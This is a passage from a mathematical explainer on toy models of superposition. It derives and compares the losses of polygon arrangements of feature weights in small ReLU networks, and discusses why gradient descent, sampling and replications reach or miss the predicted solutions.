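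The remark holds in two settings. One is sparse data where active features always equal 1. The other is a network whose columns have the lengths given by projecting the input axes, which is how the paper constructs a triangle from W ⊥ [1, 1, 1] in the same discussion. Projection gives the triangle's columns a squared length of 2/3, so each output for a feature active alone is a third too low, and the one-active loss is 3 · (1/3)²/3 = 1/9. The projected pair has squared length 1/2 and a one-active loss of 2 · (1/2)²/3 = 1/6, so the triangle is better on sparse data with these lengths. But a trained network can lengthen its columns, which removes the one-active loss in both cases and with it the triangle's advantage.

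Triangles appear in the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained with 400 features and 30 dimensions. They measure what fraction of a dimension each feature gets, and these fractions cluster at values that include 2/3, for triangles, and 1/2, for antipodal pairs. The pairs dominate over a wide range of sparsity. But those networks have far more features than dimensions, so a network that gives one feature its own dimension could add another feature opposite it. With only three features, there is no fourth to add, so the triangles in the larger networks don't test the three-feature comparison.

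Gradient descent could also stop at a triangle that isn't optimal. In the sparse limit with uniform values, opening one angle from 120° to 125° raises the loss from 0.3750 to 0.3751, and opening it further lowers the loss towards 0.333. The triangle is therefore a local minimum, but it is so shallow that the neglected terms of order p³ could remove it at moderate sparsity.

### Four features form a square

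With four features of equal importance and uniform values, the one-active loss is zero only if ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²x + bᵢ) = x for every x between 0 and 1, which requires zero bias and columns of length 1. It also requires that no two columns have a positive inner product, so every angle between them must be at least 90°. Four columns in a plane can satisfy this only if neighboring columns are exactly 90° apart.

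The four angles between neighbouring columns, taken in order around the plane, add up to 360°. Each is at least 90°, so all four are exactly 90°. The columns therefore form a square, made of two antipodal pairs at right angles. Apart from rotations and relabellings, no other arrangement has zero one-active loss.

(Two-valued features allow more freedom. A column of squared length 1 + β with a bias of −β still reconstructs a lone feature exactly, and the negative bias cancels any positive overlap up to β. The angles can then be smaller than 90°.)

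The two pairs of the square don't interfere, so each behaves as a separate copy of the two-feature model, with the same best length as before. The square's loss is therefore 2p²/3 at every p. Storing three of the four features, with one pair and one dedicated dimension, gives a loss of p²/3 + p/3, and storing two gives 2p/3. With these fixed weights and zero bias, the square has the lowest loss of the three for every p below 1.

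If the four features differ only in importance, all three possible pairings have the same loss, because each feature contributes Iᵢp²/6 whatever its partner. If they are equally important but differ in how often they are active, each pair contributes pᵢpⱼ/3 to the loss, so the best pairing puts the most frequent feature opposite the rarest one.

In their paper's opening experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features formed two antipodal pairs, and the network left out the fifth. This agrees with the square, but the check is indirect because there was a fifth feature and the features were not equally important.

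The same geometry holds in more dimensions. At most 2m non-zero vectors in m dimensions can have no positive pairwise inner products, and they reach that number only as m antipodal pairs at right angles to each other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trains ReLU networks on 12 features and finds antipodal pairs once there are at least six hidden dimensions, where 2m reaches 12. Its features are correlated in a cycle, like the months of the year, so the result doesn't directly test the calculation for independent features.

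## What happens with five or more features in two dimensions?

Four columns of W fit in a plane with neighbours at right angles, and this square reconstructs any feature that is active alone. The angles between neighbouring columns add up to 360°, so with five columns at least one angle is 72° or less. The two columns that form this angle have a positive inner product, so the ReLU does not remove their interference. The network must therefore either leave out the fifth feature or have some positive interference.

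If the model allows interference, its columns should be evenly spaced, at least when they have length 1 and the biases are zero. The one-active loss then depends only on the squared cosines of the angles below 90° between columns. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem, in which electric charges on a sphere push each other apart. For five columns in the plane, the solution is a regular pentagon. The squared cosine, set to zero beyond 90°, is a convex function of the angle from 45° upwards, so equal angles between neighbours give the smallest sum, 5 cos² 72° = 0.477. Any angle below 45° gives a larger sum, since it alone contributes more than 0.5.

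### What a negative bias gains and loses

In a pentagon with columns of length 1, a feature active alone at 0.8 produces an output of 0.25 for each of its two neighbours. A negative bias can remove these unwanted outputs. Elhage and colleagues describe this as turning small positive interference into negative interference, which the ReLU sets to zero. But the bias also lowers the output of the active feature, so the columns must be longer to compensate.

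If every column has squared length a and every bias is −ta, a feature active alone at x has output a(x − t) when x is above the threshold t, and is lost otherwise. Each neighbour is 72° away, with cosine c = 0.309, and outputs a(cx − t) if that is positive. The other two features are 144° away and stay at zero.

Each output's share of the loss follows from three integrals. It is convenient to multiply by 3, so that a feature the network ignores contributes exactly 1. A feature in the pentagon contributes

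h = 1 − a(1 − t)²(2 + t) + a²[(1 − t)³ + 2(c − t)³/c]

as long as t is between 0 and c. The terms in (c − t)³ come from the two neighbours. For a given t this is quadratic in a, so the best length is easy to find.

| Pentagon | Squared length a | Bias | Contribution h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1, no bias | 1 | 0 | 0.191 |
| Best length, no bias | 0.84 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Neighbours completely silenced (t = c) | 1.67 | −0.516 | 0.079 |
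| Best length and bias | 1.37 | −0.282 | 0.0475 |

The columns shrink to reduce the interference when there is no bias, but grow when there is one. The best bias does not reduce the neighbours' outputs all the way to zero, because weak interference adds very little to the loss once it is squared.

In the best pentagon, a feature active alone at 0.8 has an output of 0.814, and each of its neighbours has an output of 0.056. At 1, its output is 1.088, which is slightly too high, and each neighbour's output is 0.141. At 0.2, its output is 0 because the input is below the threshold t of 0.206.

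Elhage and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the compensation, ‖Wᵢ‖ = 1/(1 − bᵢ). It makes columns longer only if bᵢ is the amount subtracted. For bᵢ = 0.282, it gives a length of 1.39, well above the best length, 1.170, but close to the square of the best length.

### The closed formula for one active feature

Chen and colleagues derive the one-active loss for any W and b, not just regular polygons. In their data, each of the n features is equally likely to be the active one. Write aᵢ for ‖Wᵢ‖² and gᵢⱼ for Wᵢ·Wⱼ. The loss is then

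L = (1/3n) Σᵢ hᵢ

where hᵢ collects all the errors in output i. (This is 1/n times the one-active loss L₁ from the first section, which adds up the n cases instead of averaging them.)

For a bias between −aᵢ and zero,

hᵢ = (1 − aᵢ)² − 3(1 − aᵢ)bᵢ + 3bᵢ² + bᵢ³/aᵢ² + bᵢ³/aᵢ + Σⱼ (gᵢⱼ + bᵢ)³/gᵢⱼ

- The first three terms are the error on feature i itself if the ReLU did nothing.
- The two cubic terms are negative. They correct for small values of xᵢ, where the output would be below zero and the ReLU clips it.
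- The sum is the interference from other features. It includes only those with gᵢⱼ greater than −bᵢ, since anything weaker never lifts the output above zero.

If the bias is below −aᵢ, feature i can never switch on its own output, and the first five terms are replaced by 1.

For a positive bias, the output is never clipped when feature i is active, so the two cubic terms disappear:

hᵢ = (1 − aᵢ)² − 3(1 − aᵢ)bᵢ + 3bᵢ² + Σⱼ qᵢⱼ

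Here qᵢⱼ is the error in output i when only feature j is active. If gᵢⱼ is at least −bᵢ, the output stays at or above zero for every value of xⱼ, and qᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ² + 3gᵢⱼbᵢ + 3bᵢ². If gᵢⱼ is less than −bᵢ, the output starts at bᵢ and falls to zero before xⱼ reaches 1, and qᵢⱼ = bᵢ³/|gᵢⱼ|. A positive bias therefore causes an error even where the interference is negative.

### The polygons and their losses

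Chen and colleagues call a solution a k-gon if k stored features point to the corners of a regular polygon and the columns for the other features are zero. Setting the derivatives of the formula to zero gives two polynomial equations for the common length and bias, which they solve numerically. The last three columns of the table below follow from their results.

| k | Length | Bias | Threshold t | Contribution per stored feature | Total for the k stored features |
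|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.21 | 0.0475 | 0.237 |
| 6 | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.35 | 0.145 | 0.867 |
| 7 | 1.448 | −0.967 | 0.46 | 0.250 | 1.749 |
| 8 | 1.550 | −1.291 | 0.54 | 0.347 | 2.773 |

As the corners move closer together, the network needs a more negative bias to separate them. When the features form an octagon, the network gives no output for features with values below 0.54.

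Suppose there are six features and the network stores five of them in a pentagon. For each stored feature, aᵢ = 1.370 and bᵢ = −0.282, and the inner product with each neighbour is 1.370 × 0.309 = 0.423. The error on the feature itself is

0.1369 − 0.3133 + 0.2391 − 0.0120 − 0.0164 ≈ 0.034

and each neighbour adds (0.423 − 0.282)³/0.423 ≈ 0.0066. The total is about 0.0475, as in the table. The dropped feature has a zero column and a negative bias, so its output is always zero and it contributes 1. The loss is

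(5 × 0.0475 + 1)/(3 × 6) = 1.237/18 = 0.0687

A better bias for the dropped feature lowers this. Its output is the constant b on every input. With probability (n − 1)/n the feature is inactive, and the squared error is b². With probability 1/n it is active, and the average squared error is 1/3 − b + b². Together these give

b² − b/n + 1/(3n)

which is lowest at b = 1/(2n), the feature's mean. Compared with an output of zero, this saves 1/(4n²). For six features the best bias is 1/12, the saving is 0.0069, and the loss falls from 0.0687 to 0.0618.

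Training may not find this improvement. While the dropped feature's bias is negative, its output stays at zero, so small changes to the bias don't change the loss. The loss starts to fall only once the bias becomes positive.

Storing all six features in a hexagon gives a loss of 0.867/18 = 0.0482, which is lower still. The error on each stored feature is three times as large as in the pentagon, but there is no longer any loss from a dropped feature.

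| Solution for six features | Loss |
|---|---|
| Square, two features dropped with negative biases | 0.1111 |
| Square, two features dropped with the best bias | 0.0972 |
| Pentagon, one dropped with a negative bias | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, one dropped with the best bias | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 |

The gain from each additional corner shrinks quickly. In units of h, where dropping a feature adds 1 to the loss, going from a square to a pentagon lowers the loss by 0.763. The sixth corner lowers it by 0.370 and the seventh by 0.119. An eighth raises it by 0.024, so with eight features a heptagon that drops one is slightly better than an octagon. This comparison covers only regular polygons, and an irregular arrangement of eight columns might do better than both.

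### What is proved and what is conjectured

A critical point is a setting of the weights and biases where the loss has zero slope in every direction. Chen and colleagues prove that k-gons with k from 4 to 8 are critical points, including when there are more than k features and the rest are dropped. They also show that when k is from 5 to 8 and there are exactly k features, the loss curves upwards in every direction except rotating the whole polygon, so these polygons are local minima.

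If a pentagon, hexagon, heptagon or octagon leaves out some features and their biases are negative, the minimum is flat. The omitted features' biases can take any negative value, and their columns can have nonzero length, without changing the loss, as long as every output that was zero stays zero. With six features, a pentagon can therefore be a local minimum even though the hexagon has a lower loss.

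A dropped feature may instead have its best positive bias and still give a critical point. There are more variants of the square because a corner's bias can be so negative that its output never switches on. For six features, the classification has 18 families of critical points, 15 of which are squares of some kind. Their losses range from 0.0972 to 1/3, the loss of a network that outputs nothing. The paper does not claim that the list is complete.

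There are two conjectures for k above 8. The first is that k-gons are critical points whenever k is a multiple of 4. This is supported by plots for multiples of 4 up to 204, in which the two equations always have a common solution. The second is that k-gons are not critical points for any other k above 8. Chen and colleagues found no solution for any such k up to 203.

The second conjecture is broader than the search behind it, which considered only polygons where all columns less than 90° apart still interfere after the bias is applied. A nonagon with a more negative bias is a critical point. Each column of a nonagon has two neighbours at 40°, with cosine 0.766, and two at 80°, with cosine 0.174. If the threshold t is above 0.174, columns 80° apart do not interfere, and the formula for the pentagon applies with c = 0.766. This formula has a minimum at t ≈ 0.590 and a ≈ 2.615, which corresponds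 to a length of 1.617 and a bias of −1.542.

This is a minimum only among regular nonagons, but by symmetry it is a critical point among all arrangements. The nine lengths play identical roles, so the loss has the same slope with respect to each, and these slopes are all zero if the slope with respect to their common value is zero. The same holds for the biases. The slopes for the nine angles are also equal, and because the angles must add up to 360°, any changes to them sum to zero and their first-order effects on the loss cancel.

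None of these larger polygons looks useful. The nonagon's total contribution is 3.87, compared with 3.75 for a heptagon that drops two features. For k = 12, Chen and colleagues report a solution with length 1.033 and bias −0.467. Its total contribution is 7.05, compared with 6.75 for a heptagon that drops five features.

### Pentagon or two pairs on denser data

With five features, the natural alternative to the pentagon is to store four as two antipodal pairs and drop the fifth. When exactly one feature is active, the pentagon's loss is 0.237/15 = 0.0158, much lower than the pairs' loss of 0.0567, even with the best bias for the dropped feature.

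The one-active formula omits L₀, the loss on inputs with no active features, which here affects only the dropped feature's bias. It also omits L₂ to L₅, the loss on inputs with two or more active features. Those inputs are hard to reconstruct with the pentagon because any two of its features interfere.

In the pentagon with length 1.170 and bias −0.282, let the features be numbered in order around it. If the first and third are active, at 0.8 and 0.5, they reduce each other's outputs because their columns are 144° apart. The first output is 0.26 instead of 0.8, and the third is zero instead of 0.5. The second feature is inactive, but its column lies between theirs, so they raise its output to 0.27. The squared error is 0.61. With two antipodal pairs, it would be 0.5 if the two active features were in the same pair and zero if they were in different pairs. The pentagon's error is smaller when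 the active features are neighbours. If the first and second are active at the same values, the squared error is 0.11.

The full loss of a regular pentagon can be worked out for any p. Since all five outputs have the same average error, one is enough. The output for the first feature is a·ReLU(x₁ + Y), where

Y = 0.309(x₂ + x₅) − 0.809(x₃ + x₄) − t

and the two numbers are the cosines of 72° and 36°. Expanding the square gives

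L = 5[p/3 − 2apC + a²(SA + pB)]

Here A is the average of ReLU(Y)², B is the average of ReLU(x + Y)², and C is the average of x·ReLU(x + Y), with x uniform between 0 and 1. All three are averages over polynomial pieces, with one set of pieces for each combination of active features. The best a is pC/(SA + pB), which leaves only t to search over.

For the two pairs, the loss is twice the best antipodal loss from Gerraty's formula, plus p/3 − p²/4 for the dropped feature.

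| Activity p | Sparsity S | Best pentagon | Its bias | Two pairs, fifth dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0010 | −0.28 | 0.0034 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0089 | −0.25 | 0.0177 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.026 | −0.21 | 0.037 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.080 | −0.13 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.112 | −0.08 | 0.109 |

The loss curves cross at p ≈ 0.22 (S ≈ 0.78). On denser data, the two pairs have the lower loss, at least among these two shapes. Giving the pairs a small bias as well hardly changes this.

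The one-active approximation becomes inaccurate long before the crossing. At p = 0.05, inputs with one active feature are almost ten times as common as inputs with two, but they account for only about 0.0033 of the pentagon's loss of 0.0089. Most of the rest comes from inputs with two active features, whose average error is about 15 times as large. The loss of the two pairs is more than three times the pentagon's at p = 0.01, but only twice the pentagon's at p = 0.05.

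The bias also moves towards zero on denser data. Two active features that are far apart already lower each other's outputs, and a negative bias lowers them further.

At 80% sparsity, the pentagon does slightly better than two pairs in the table, but the network in Elhage and colleagues' opening experiment formed two pairs. The table is calculated for equally important features. In the experiment, the fifth feature was the least important, so dropping it added less to the loss.

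### Making one feature rarer

The same switch can happen at a fixed overall sparsity if how often a single feature is active changes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active with probability p = 0.05, and the features formed a regular pentagon. They then varied how often one of the features was active.

If one feature was active more often than the others, the other columns moved away from it, and if it was active less often, they moved closer. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs, and the rare feature's column went to zero.

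Gradient descent often stopped at a worse arrangement in this experiment, and two hidden dimensions were much harder to optimise than three, so the authors trained each network several times and kept the best result. The discarded runs also gave the loss of each shape on both sides of the switch. The two loss curves cross at the switch, which makes it a first-order transition.

The one-active formula roughly predicts where the crossing occurs. Suppose the rare feature is active ρ times as often as each of the others. If the pentagon stays regular, each feature produces a total error of 0.0475, in the units of h, when it is active alone. Weighted by how often each feature is active, these errors add up to 0.0475(4 + ρ) for the pentagon. The corresponding sum for the two pairs is ρ, all from the dropped feature. The two sums are equal at ρ ≈ 0.2.

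At p = 0.05 this estimate is too low, because it ignores inputs with several active features. With those inputs included, a regular pentagon with its weights fixed at the best values for ρ = 1 has a loss of about 0.0062 + 0.0027ρ, and the two pairs have a loss of about 0.0017 + 0.0167ρ. These losses are equal at ρ ≈ 0.32, where the rare feature is active about 1.6% of the time. If the pentagon can change its shape, as it did in the experiment, its loss is lower and it collapses only when the feature is rarer than this.

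The two slopes show why the collapse is abrupt. Including the fifth feature in a pentagon adds loss mainly because it crowds the other four columns together, whether or not the fifth feature is active. This added loss hardly falls as the fifth feature becomes rarer, while the loss from dropping the feature falls in direct proportion to ρ.

### Why squares are harder to analyse

The square has the simplest parameters of all the k-gons, with weight vectors of length 1 and zero biases, but the loss near it is the hardest to describe. The formula for the one-active loss depends on the signs of the inner products and biases, and the square lies where the regions for several formulas meet.

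When two neighbouring columns are at 90°, their inner product g is zero. If the angle shrinks slightly while the biases stay at zero, g becomes positive, and each feature adds an average error of g²/3 to the other's output. If the angle grows, g becomes negative and there is no error. The loss has zero slope from both sides, so the square is a critical point, but the second derivative is 2/3 on the positive side of g = 0 and 0 on the negative side.

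The usual way to study a critical point is to use the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, to count the directions in which the loss curves upwards. A square has no single Hessian. Chen and colleagues need this count to calculate the local learning coefficient, which measures how complex a solution is and in simple cases equals half the count. The pentagon has a coefficient of 7. For a square with exactly four features, they get 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on the side from which they approach it. For a square with more than four features, they have no theoretical value and rely on numerical estimates.

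An octagon also has columns at exactly 90°, but its bias is −1.29. A slightly positive inner product is far too weak to lift an output above zero, so the error is zero on both sides of 90° and one formula applies all around the octagon. For the same reason, dropped features cause no problems in the larger polygons. In a square, the stored features have zero bias, and no direction in the plane is at 90° or more to all four of their columns. A dropped feature's column therefore interferes with at least one of them if it grows even slightly.

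## Do trained networks reach the predicted solutions?

The exact solutions give the weights with the lowest loss, but gradient descent stops wherever small steps no longer reduce the loss. Trained networks reproduce the main regions of the phase diagrams, and when networks with six features in two dimensions are trained, their loss plateaus at the values for the squares and polygons described above. But training can end at a solution much worse than the best one, and averaging over several runs mixes good solutions with bad ones.

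### The trained phase diagrams

At each point of their two-feature diagram, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks with a bias, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine. The importance I of the extra feature ranged from 0.1 to 10, and the activity p from 1 down to 0.01. (The paper labels the p axis sparsity, but its values are 1 − S.) As in the theoretical diagram, the colours show the length of the extra feature's column and its overlap with the other feature.

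The trained diagram has the same three regions as the theoretical one. Elhage and colleagues see a phase change in both diagrams, and they draw the same conclusion for three features in two dimensions. They compare the diagrams by eye, so a small shift in a boundary would be hard to notice.

Near the left edge, the trained and theoretical boundaries should agree partly because two corrections nearly cancel. The trained networks had a bias and free weights, which the theoretical diagram omits. At I = 0.1, the fixed pair [1, −1] overtakes a dropped feature at p = 0.18 without a bias. Giving the dropped feature its best bias lowers this crossover to 0.16. Letting the weights vary as well raises it to about 0.19, according to the small-p formula with its largest correction.

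### Why the diagram blurs at equal importance

The trained diagram has a blurry patch at equal importance on dense data, which McGrath attributed to the best weights changing smoothly with sparsity. In the network with a bias, the best equal and opposite weights at equal importance also change gradually, from ±1.01 at S = 0.8 to ±0.76 at S = 0.3. Even perfectly trained networks would therefore show a gradual fade in that patch.

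Averaging over runs also obscures the solutions that individual networks reach. With a bias, dense data and equal importance, all weights with w₁² + w₂² = 1 have the same loss to within about 0.1%, so the angle at which a run stops depends mostly on where it started. If the angles are random, the extra feature's average length is 2/π ≈ 0.64 and its average overlap is 1/2, but hardly any individual network has these values.

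This explanation applies only near I = 1. At I = 0.9, turning W from [1, 0] to [0, 1] raises the dense loss by 11%, which gives gradient descent a clearer slope to follow.

With three features in two dimensions, averaging also blurs the vertical line at I = 1, where the extra feature switches from sharing a dimension to having its own. At exactly I = 1, any two of the three features can share a dimension. The extra feature is one of the two in two-thirds of runs, so its average overlap is 2/3 even if every run finds a best solution.

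Slightly to the left of the line, a run can settle on the wrong pair. At I = 0.9 on sparse data, pairing the first two features gives a loss of 0.333p², while pairing the extra feature with one of them gives 0.317p². But turning the columns from the worse arrangement to the better one takes them through a triangle with a higher loss, 0.363p². A run that starts near the worse arrangement can therefore stay there, so the average over nine runs changes gradually across the line, even though the lowest-loss arrangement switches abruptly there.

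### A second minimum survives the bias

In the two-feature network without a bias, more than half of small random starts lead to the averaging solution, however sparse the data. Discarding the worst run in ten removes few of these. For example, if five of ten runs at S = 0.95 reach the averaging solution and the other five reach the antipodal pair, the average loss after discarding the worst run is 0.0076, about nine times the pair's loss of 0.0008. The extra feature's average length is 0.87 and its average overlap is 0.78, so the point would look like a somewhat weak antipodal pair. Keeping only the best run would give the correct answer.

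The networks in the trained diagram had a bias, so the bias-free calculation doesn't show whether they have a similar second minimum. But it follows from the definitions that they can also get stuck with same-sign weights. In a network with two equally important features, one weight has to pass through zero for the weights to go from the same sign to opposite signs. The output for that feature is then constant, so its average squared error is at least the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. If a network with same-sign weights already has a loss below this value, it cannot reach opposite signs without its loss rising along the way.

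Networks like this exist at every sparsity between 0 and 1. One has W = [0.92, 0.38] and the best biases for a linear model, which are −0.021 and 0.050 at S = 0.8. Without the ReLU, its loss would be exactly the variance, 0.0567. The ReLU lowers the loss to 0.0564 by changing the first output from −0.021 to the correct value of zero on empty inputs, which make up 64% of all inputs. This small reduction puts the network below the barrier, but its loss is still more than four times that of the best antipodal pair (0.013).

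A similar problem arises in the plane, where neighbouring columns can swap places only by briefly pointing in the same direction or by shrinking to zero, and both usually raise the loss. In three dimensions, two columns can move around each other, which is a likely reason why Elhage and colleagues found two hidden dimensions so much harder to optimise. The choice of runs also affects how to interpret the paper's results, because the pentagon experiment shows the best run while the phase diagrams show an average of nine.

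### Independent replications

McGrath and Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who commented on the paper, reproduced its phase diagrams. Each wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, so a bug in the original code is unlikely to explain the diagrams. Any faithful copy of the procedure would still reproduce the effects of averaging.

The notebook *Even Smaller Models of Superposition* trains two-feature networks with a bias on 800 inputs, keeping another 200 for evaluation, and uses one random seed per setting. It uses AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. With S = 0.8, equal importance and 10,000 steps, the ReLU network learns weights of opposite signs, as the exact solution predicts. The near-linear result on dense data also fits the exact solution.

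The notebook gives both [1, −1] and [0.7, −0.7] as examples of what a sparse run might learn, and attributes the difference to the random start, but the two are not equally good under the exact loss. At S = 0.8, weights of ±0.71 with a bias of p/2 have a loss of 0.041, about three times the best pair's, and increasing the size of the weights lowers it. A run that ended near ±0.7 would have stopped before converging.

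The notebook also reports that its linear network is unstable on sparse data with equal importance, and suggests local minima as the cause. The exact linear loss has a ring of equally good directions for W and no other local minima, so different runs can end at different angles with almost the same loss. In a finite sample, one feature usually varies slightly more than the other, and gradient descent slowly turns W towards it. Among 800 inputs at S = 0.8, each feature is active about 160 times, give or take 11.

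The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* trains a bias-free version of the diagram, with the extra feature's importance between 0 and 5. The post describes the result as quite noisy and not a perfect match for the theoretical diagram, though not far off. Part of the mismatch must come from the list of candidate solutions, which leaves out the averaging solution. Another difficulty is that the colours depend only on the absolute values of the two weights, so the averaging solution gets the same kind of colour as an antipodal pair with short weights.

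*Toy Models of Superposition - Code Companion* (2024), a notebook begun by one reader, reproduces every plot in the original paper, including the phase diagrams. Its announcement gives no numerical comparison with the exact losses, so it is mainly evidence that other people can reproduce the plots.

### Gradient descent pauses at the listed polygons

For six features in two dimensions, Chen and colleagues compared numbers instead of colours. They generated 1,000 training inputs, each with exactly one active feature, and trained the network in batches of 20 for 4,500 passes over the data. They started each run from one of the squares on their list of critical points, with small random changes to the weights and biases, so that training would quickly pass through several high-loss solutions.

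The loss stayed almost constant for long periods and then dropped suddenly. Each plateau matched a critical point on the list. In several runs, the network left a square with a loss of 0.104 and settled at a pentagon with a loss of 0.069. In that square, one of the two dropped features had its best bias. Other runs moved only between different kinds of square. About a quarter of the 30 random seeds produced at least one such transition.

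In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 400 runs from weights sampled to fit just 100 training inputs. These runs also paused at losses on the list, which is good evidence that the formula describes the loss surface that training follows. Neither experiment used an ordinary random start, so the results do not show how often a newly initialised network would reach each polygon.

The runs never went from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon has the lower loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that this step may occur, but with low probability. The shape of the loss around a pentagon explains why it should be rare.

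If the dropped feature has a negative bias and a short enough column, small changes to the bias or column don't affect the loss, as explained above. Sampling random batches doesn't change this, because the gradient with respect to both is zero for each input separately.

If the dropped feature has its best positive bias, 1/12, the output does respond to small changes. But lengthening the column from zero then raises the loss. For a column of small length ε, the extra interference in the sixth output, summed over the five stored features, is

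ε² · 1.37 · (5/2)/3 ≈ 1.14ε²

where 1.37 is the squared length of the pentagon's columns. The interference terms proportional to ε cancel, because the five columns of a regular pentagon add up to zero. The error on the sixth feature itself falls by

2ε² · (1/3 − 1/24) ≈ 0.58ε²

The interference is about twice the gain, so gradient descent pushes the column back towards zero. The hexagon becomes worthwhile only after a larger change, in which the other five columns also move to make room.

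### Sampling does find the hexagon

Chen and colleagues also used Bayesian sampling, which draws many settings of the weights and biases instead of following the slope downhill. Settings that fit the training data well are more likely to be drawn. For the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data, they gave each weight and bias a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

With few training inputs, the samples can favour a solution with a higher loss but more freedom in the weights. The local learning coefficient λ measures this freedom. The volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than δ shrinks roughly as δ^λ for small δ, so a smaller λ means more of the surrounding weights are almost as good.

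For N training inputs, the theory assigns each solution a score of approximately

F = N·L + λ ln N + c

and the samples should mostly lie near the solution with the lowest score. L is the loss. The paper takes c from the prior, as half the sum of the squared weights and biases, which penalises solutions with large weights.

A pentagon has λ = 7 and a hexagon has λ = 8.5. The difference of 1.5 is half of three, because storing the sixth feature fixes three numbers that were free in the pentagon: two for its column and one for its bias. The hexagon's loss is 0.02055 lower and its c is 2.75 higher. The two scores are equal when

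0.02055N = 1.5 ln N + 2.75

which gives N ≈ 601. With fewer inputs the pentagon should be more common, and with more inputs the hexagon should be.

For each value of N, Chen and colleagues generated ten datasets and ran six sampling chains on each, starting from random weights. They classified each sample by the number of corners in the shape formed by the columns and the number of positive biases. The most common shape changed from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 training inputs. With five features, they also predicted and found a change from squares to pentagons.

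The close match for six features is weaker evidence than it looks. Without c, the same equation gives N ≈ 445, so the prior accounts for a substantial part of the prediction. The paper says that constant terms of this kind are not well understood and assumes that the prior contributes most of them. The prediction of 601 inputs also uses the full squared error, so it applies to the experiment only if the sampler did the same. The paper's probability model uses half the squared error, which would put L/2 in the score and move the crossing to about 1,320 inputs.

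Sampling can get stuck near local minima, much as gradient descent does, when the data constrain the weights tightly. When the data constrain them loosely, the sampler can cross the barrier between pentagon and hexagon. Below about 400 inputs, many samples were far from any known critical point. At 4,000 inputs, the chains rarely left the region where they started. Most stayed near a pentagon with its best bias, and the share of hexagons depended mainly on how many chains had started near one.

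### Stopping too early can look like superposition

A run can also end at the wrong weights because training was too short. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained the tied ReLU model with 20 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions. Every feature can have a dedicated dimension, so none of them need to overlap. After 1,500 training steps, however, about 8% of the features counted as superposed at S = 0.95, and about 82% at S = 0.99. With the same settings but 8,000 steps, every feature had a dedicated dimension in each of three runs, and the loss was close to zero.

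The apparent superposition was left over from the random initialization. Bal classified features by their share of a dimension, which is the squared length of a feature's column divided by the sum of the squared projections of all columns onto that column's direction. For 20 columns of equal length with random directions in 20 dimensions, this share is about 1/(1 + 19/20) ≈ 0.51. An untrained network therefore looks almost the same by this measure as a network of antipodal pairs, where the share is exactly 1/2.

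Sparse data slow training because each feature appears in fewer batches. In the two-feature model, the part of the loss from inputs with one active feature is proportional to pS. This factor is 16 times smaller at S = 0.99 than at S = 0.8, so plain gradient descent with the same step size needs roughly 16 times as many steps to correct the same error. Optimisers such as AdamW partly compensate by rescaling their steps, but they still have to estimate the direction from rare events. A phase diagram that uses the same number of steps at every sparsity is therefore least reliable at the sparse end, where theory predicts the most superposition.

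### What a fair test needs

A trained network can test a formula only if it matches the formula's assumptions. Including a bias can change which solution is best. At S = 0.3 and equal importance, for example, the averaging solution is best without a bias, but an antipodal pair beats it with one. The active values must also follow the distribution the formula assumes, which can decide whether three sparse features form a triangle or a pair plus one feature with a dedicated dimension. Weight decay should be zero unless the formula includes a penalty on the weights. Even then, AdamW's weight decay is not equivalent to adding that penalty to the loss, because it shrinks the weights separately from the rescaled gradient steps.

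The number of training runs should depend on how often a run reaches the best solution. If one run in ten reaches it, a set of ten runs will miss it 35% of the time, and a set of 50 will miss it 0.5% of the time. The starting weights should include all combinations of signs, and each run should continue until the weights stop changing, not for a fixed number of steps.

Calculating the final loss from the exact formula instead of a test sample also helps. At S = 0.99, both features of a two-feature model are active in only one input in 10,000. These inputs account for nearly all of the antipodal pair's loss, but a test set of 5,000 inputs will often contain none of them.

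The test should report the lowest loss over all runs, the average loss, and the weights of the best run. The lowest loss shows whether any run reached the predicted solution, and its gap from the average shows how much worse a typical run does.

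## How much do the thresholds depend on the data, the loss, the activation and the size?

Nearly all the thresholds so far assume independent features, a loss that counts every output, a ReLU and only a few features. Changing any one of these assumptions can move or remove a threshold, and in most cases the smallest models are simple enough to show why.

### Features that occur together

Real features often occur together. For example, a photograph that contains a floppy ear usually also contains a dog. Suppose each of two features is active with probability p, and both are active with probability q. When they are active, their values are still independent and uniform.

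The antipodal pair W = [1, −1] makes errors only when both features are active, so its loss is q(1 + I)/6. Dropping the extra feature still costs Ip/3. The pair therefore has the lower loss when

q/p < 2I/(1 + I)

The ratio q/p is the probability that one feature is active given that the other is. For independent features it equals p, which gives back the earlier threshold. (If the two features also share the same value whenever they are both active, the threshold halves to I/(1 + I).)

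In the bias-free network, this substitution works for more than the fixed pair. Empty inputs add nothing to the loss. Dividing the probabilities of the other inputs by p gives a weight of 1 − q/p to each kind of input with one active feature, and q/p to inputs with both. Independent features with activity q/p have the same relative weights. Gerraty's whole solution therefore applies with q/p in place of p, and at equal importance the best weights switch from the antipodal pair to the averaging solution at q/p ≈ 0.582, however rare the features are.

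The table shows four cases at p = 0.1 and equal importance, without a bias. The averaging solution has loss p/3 − q/4.

| How the features occur | q/p | Loss of [1, 0] | Loss of [1, −1] | Loss of averaging solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Independently | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| Together half the time | 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| Always together | 1 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

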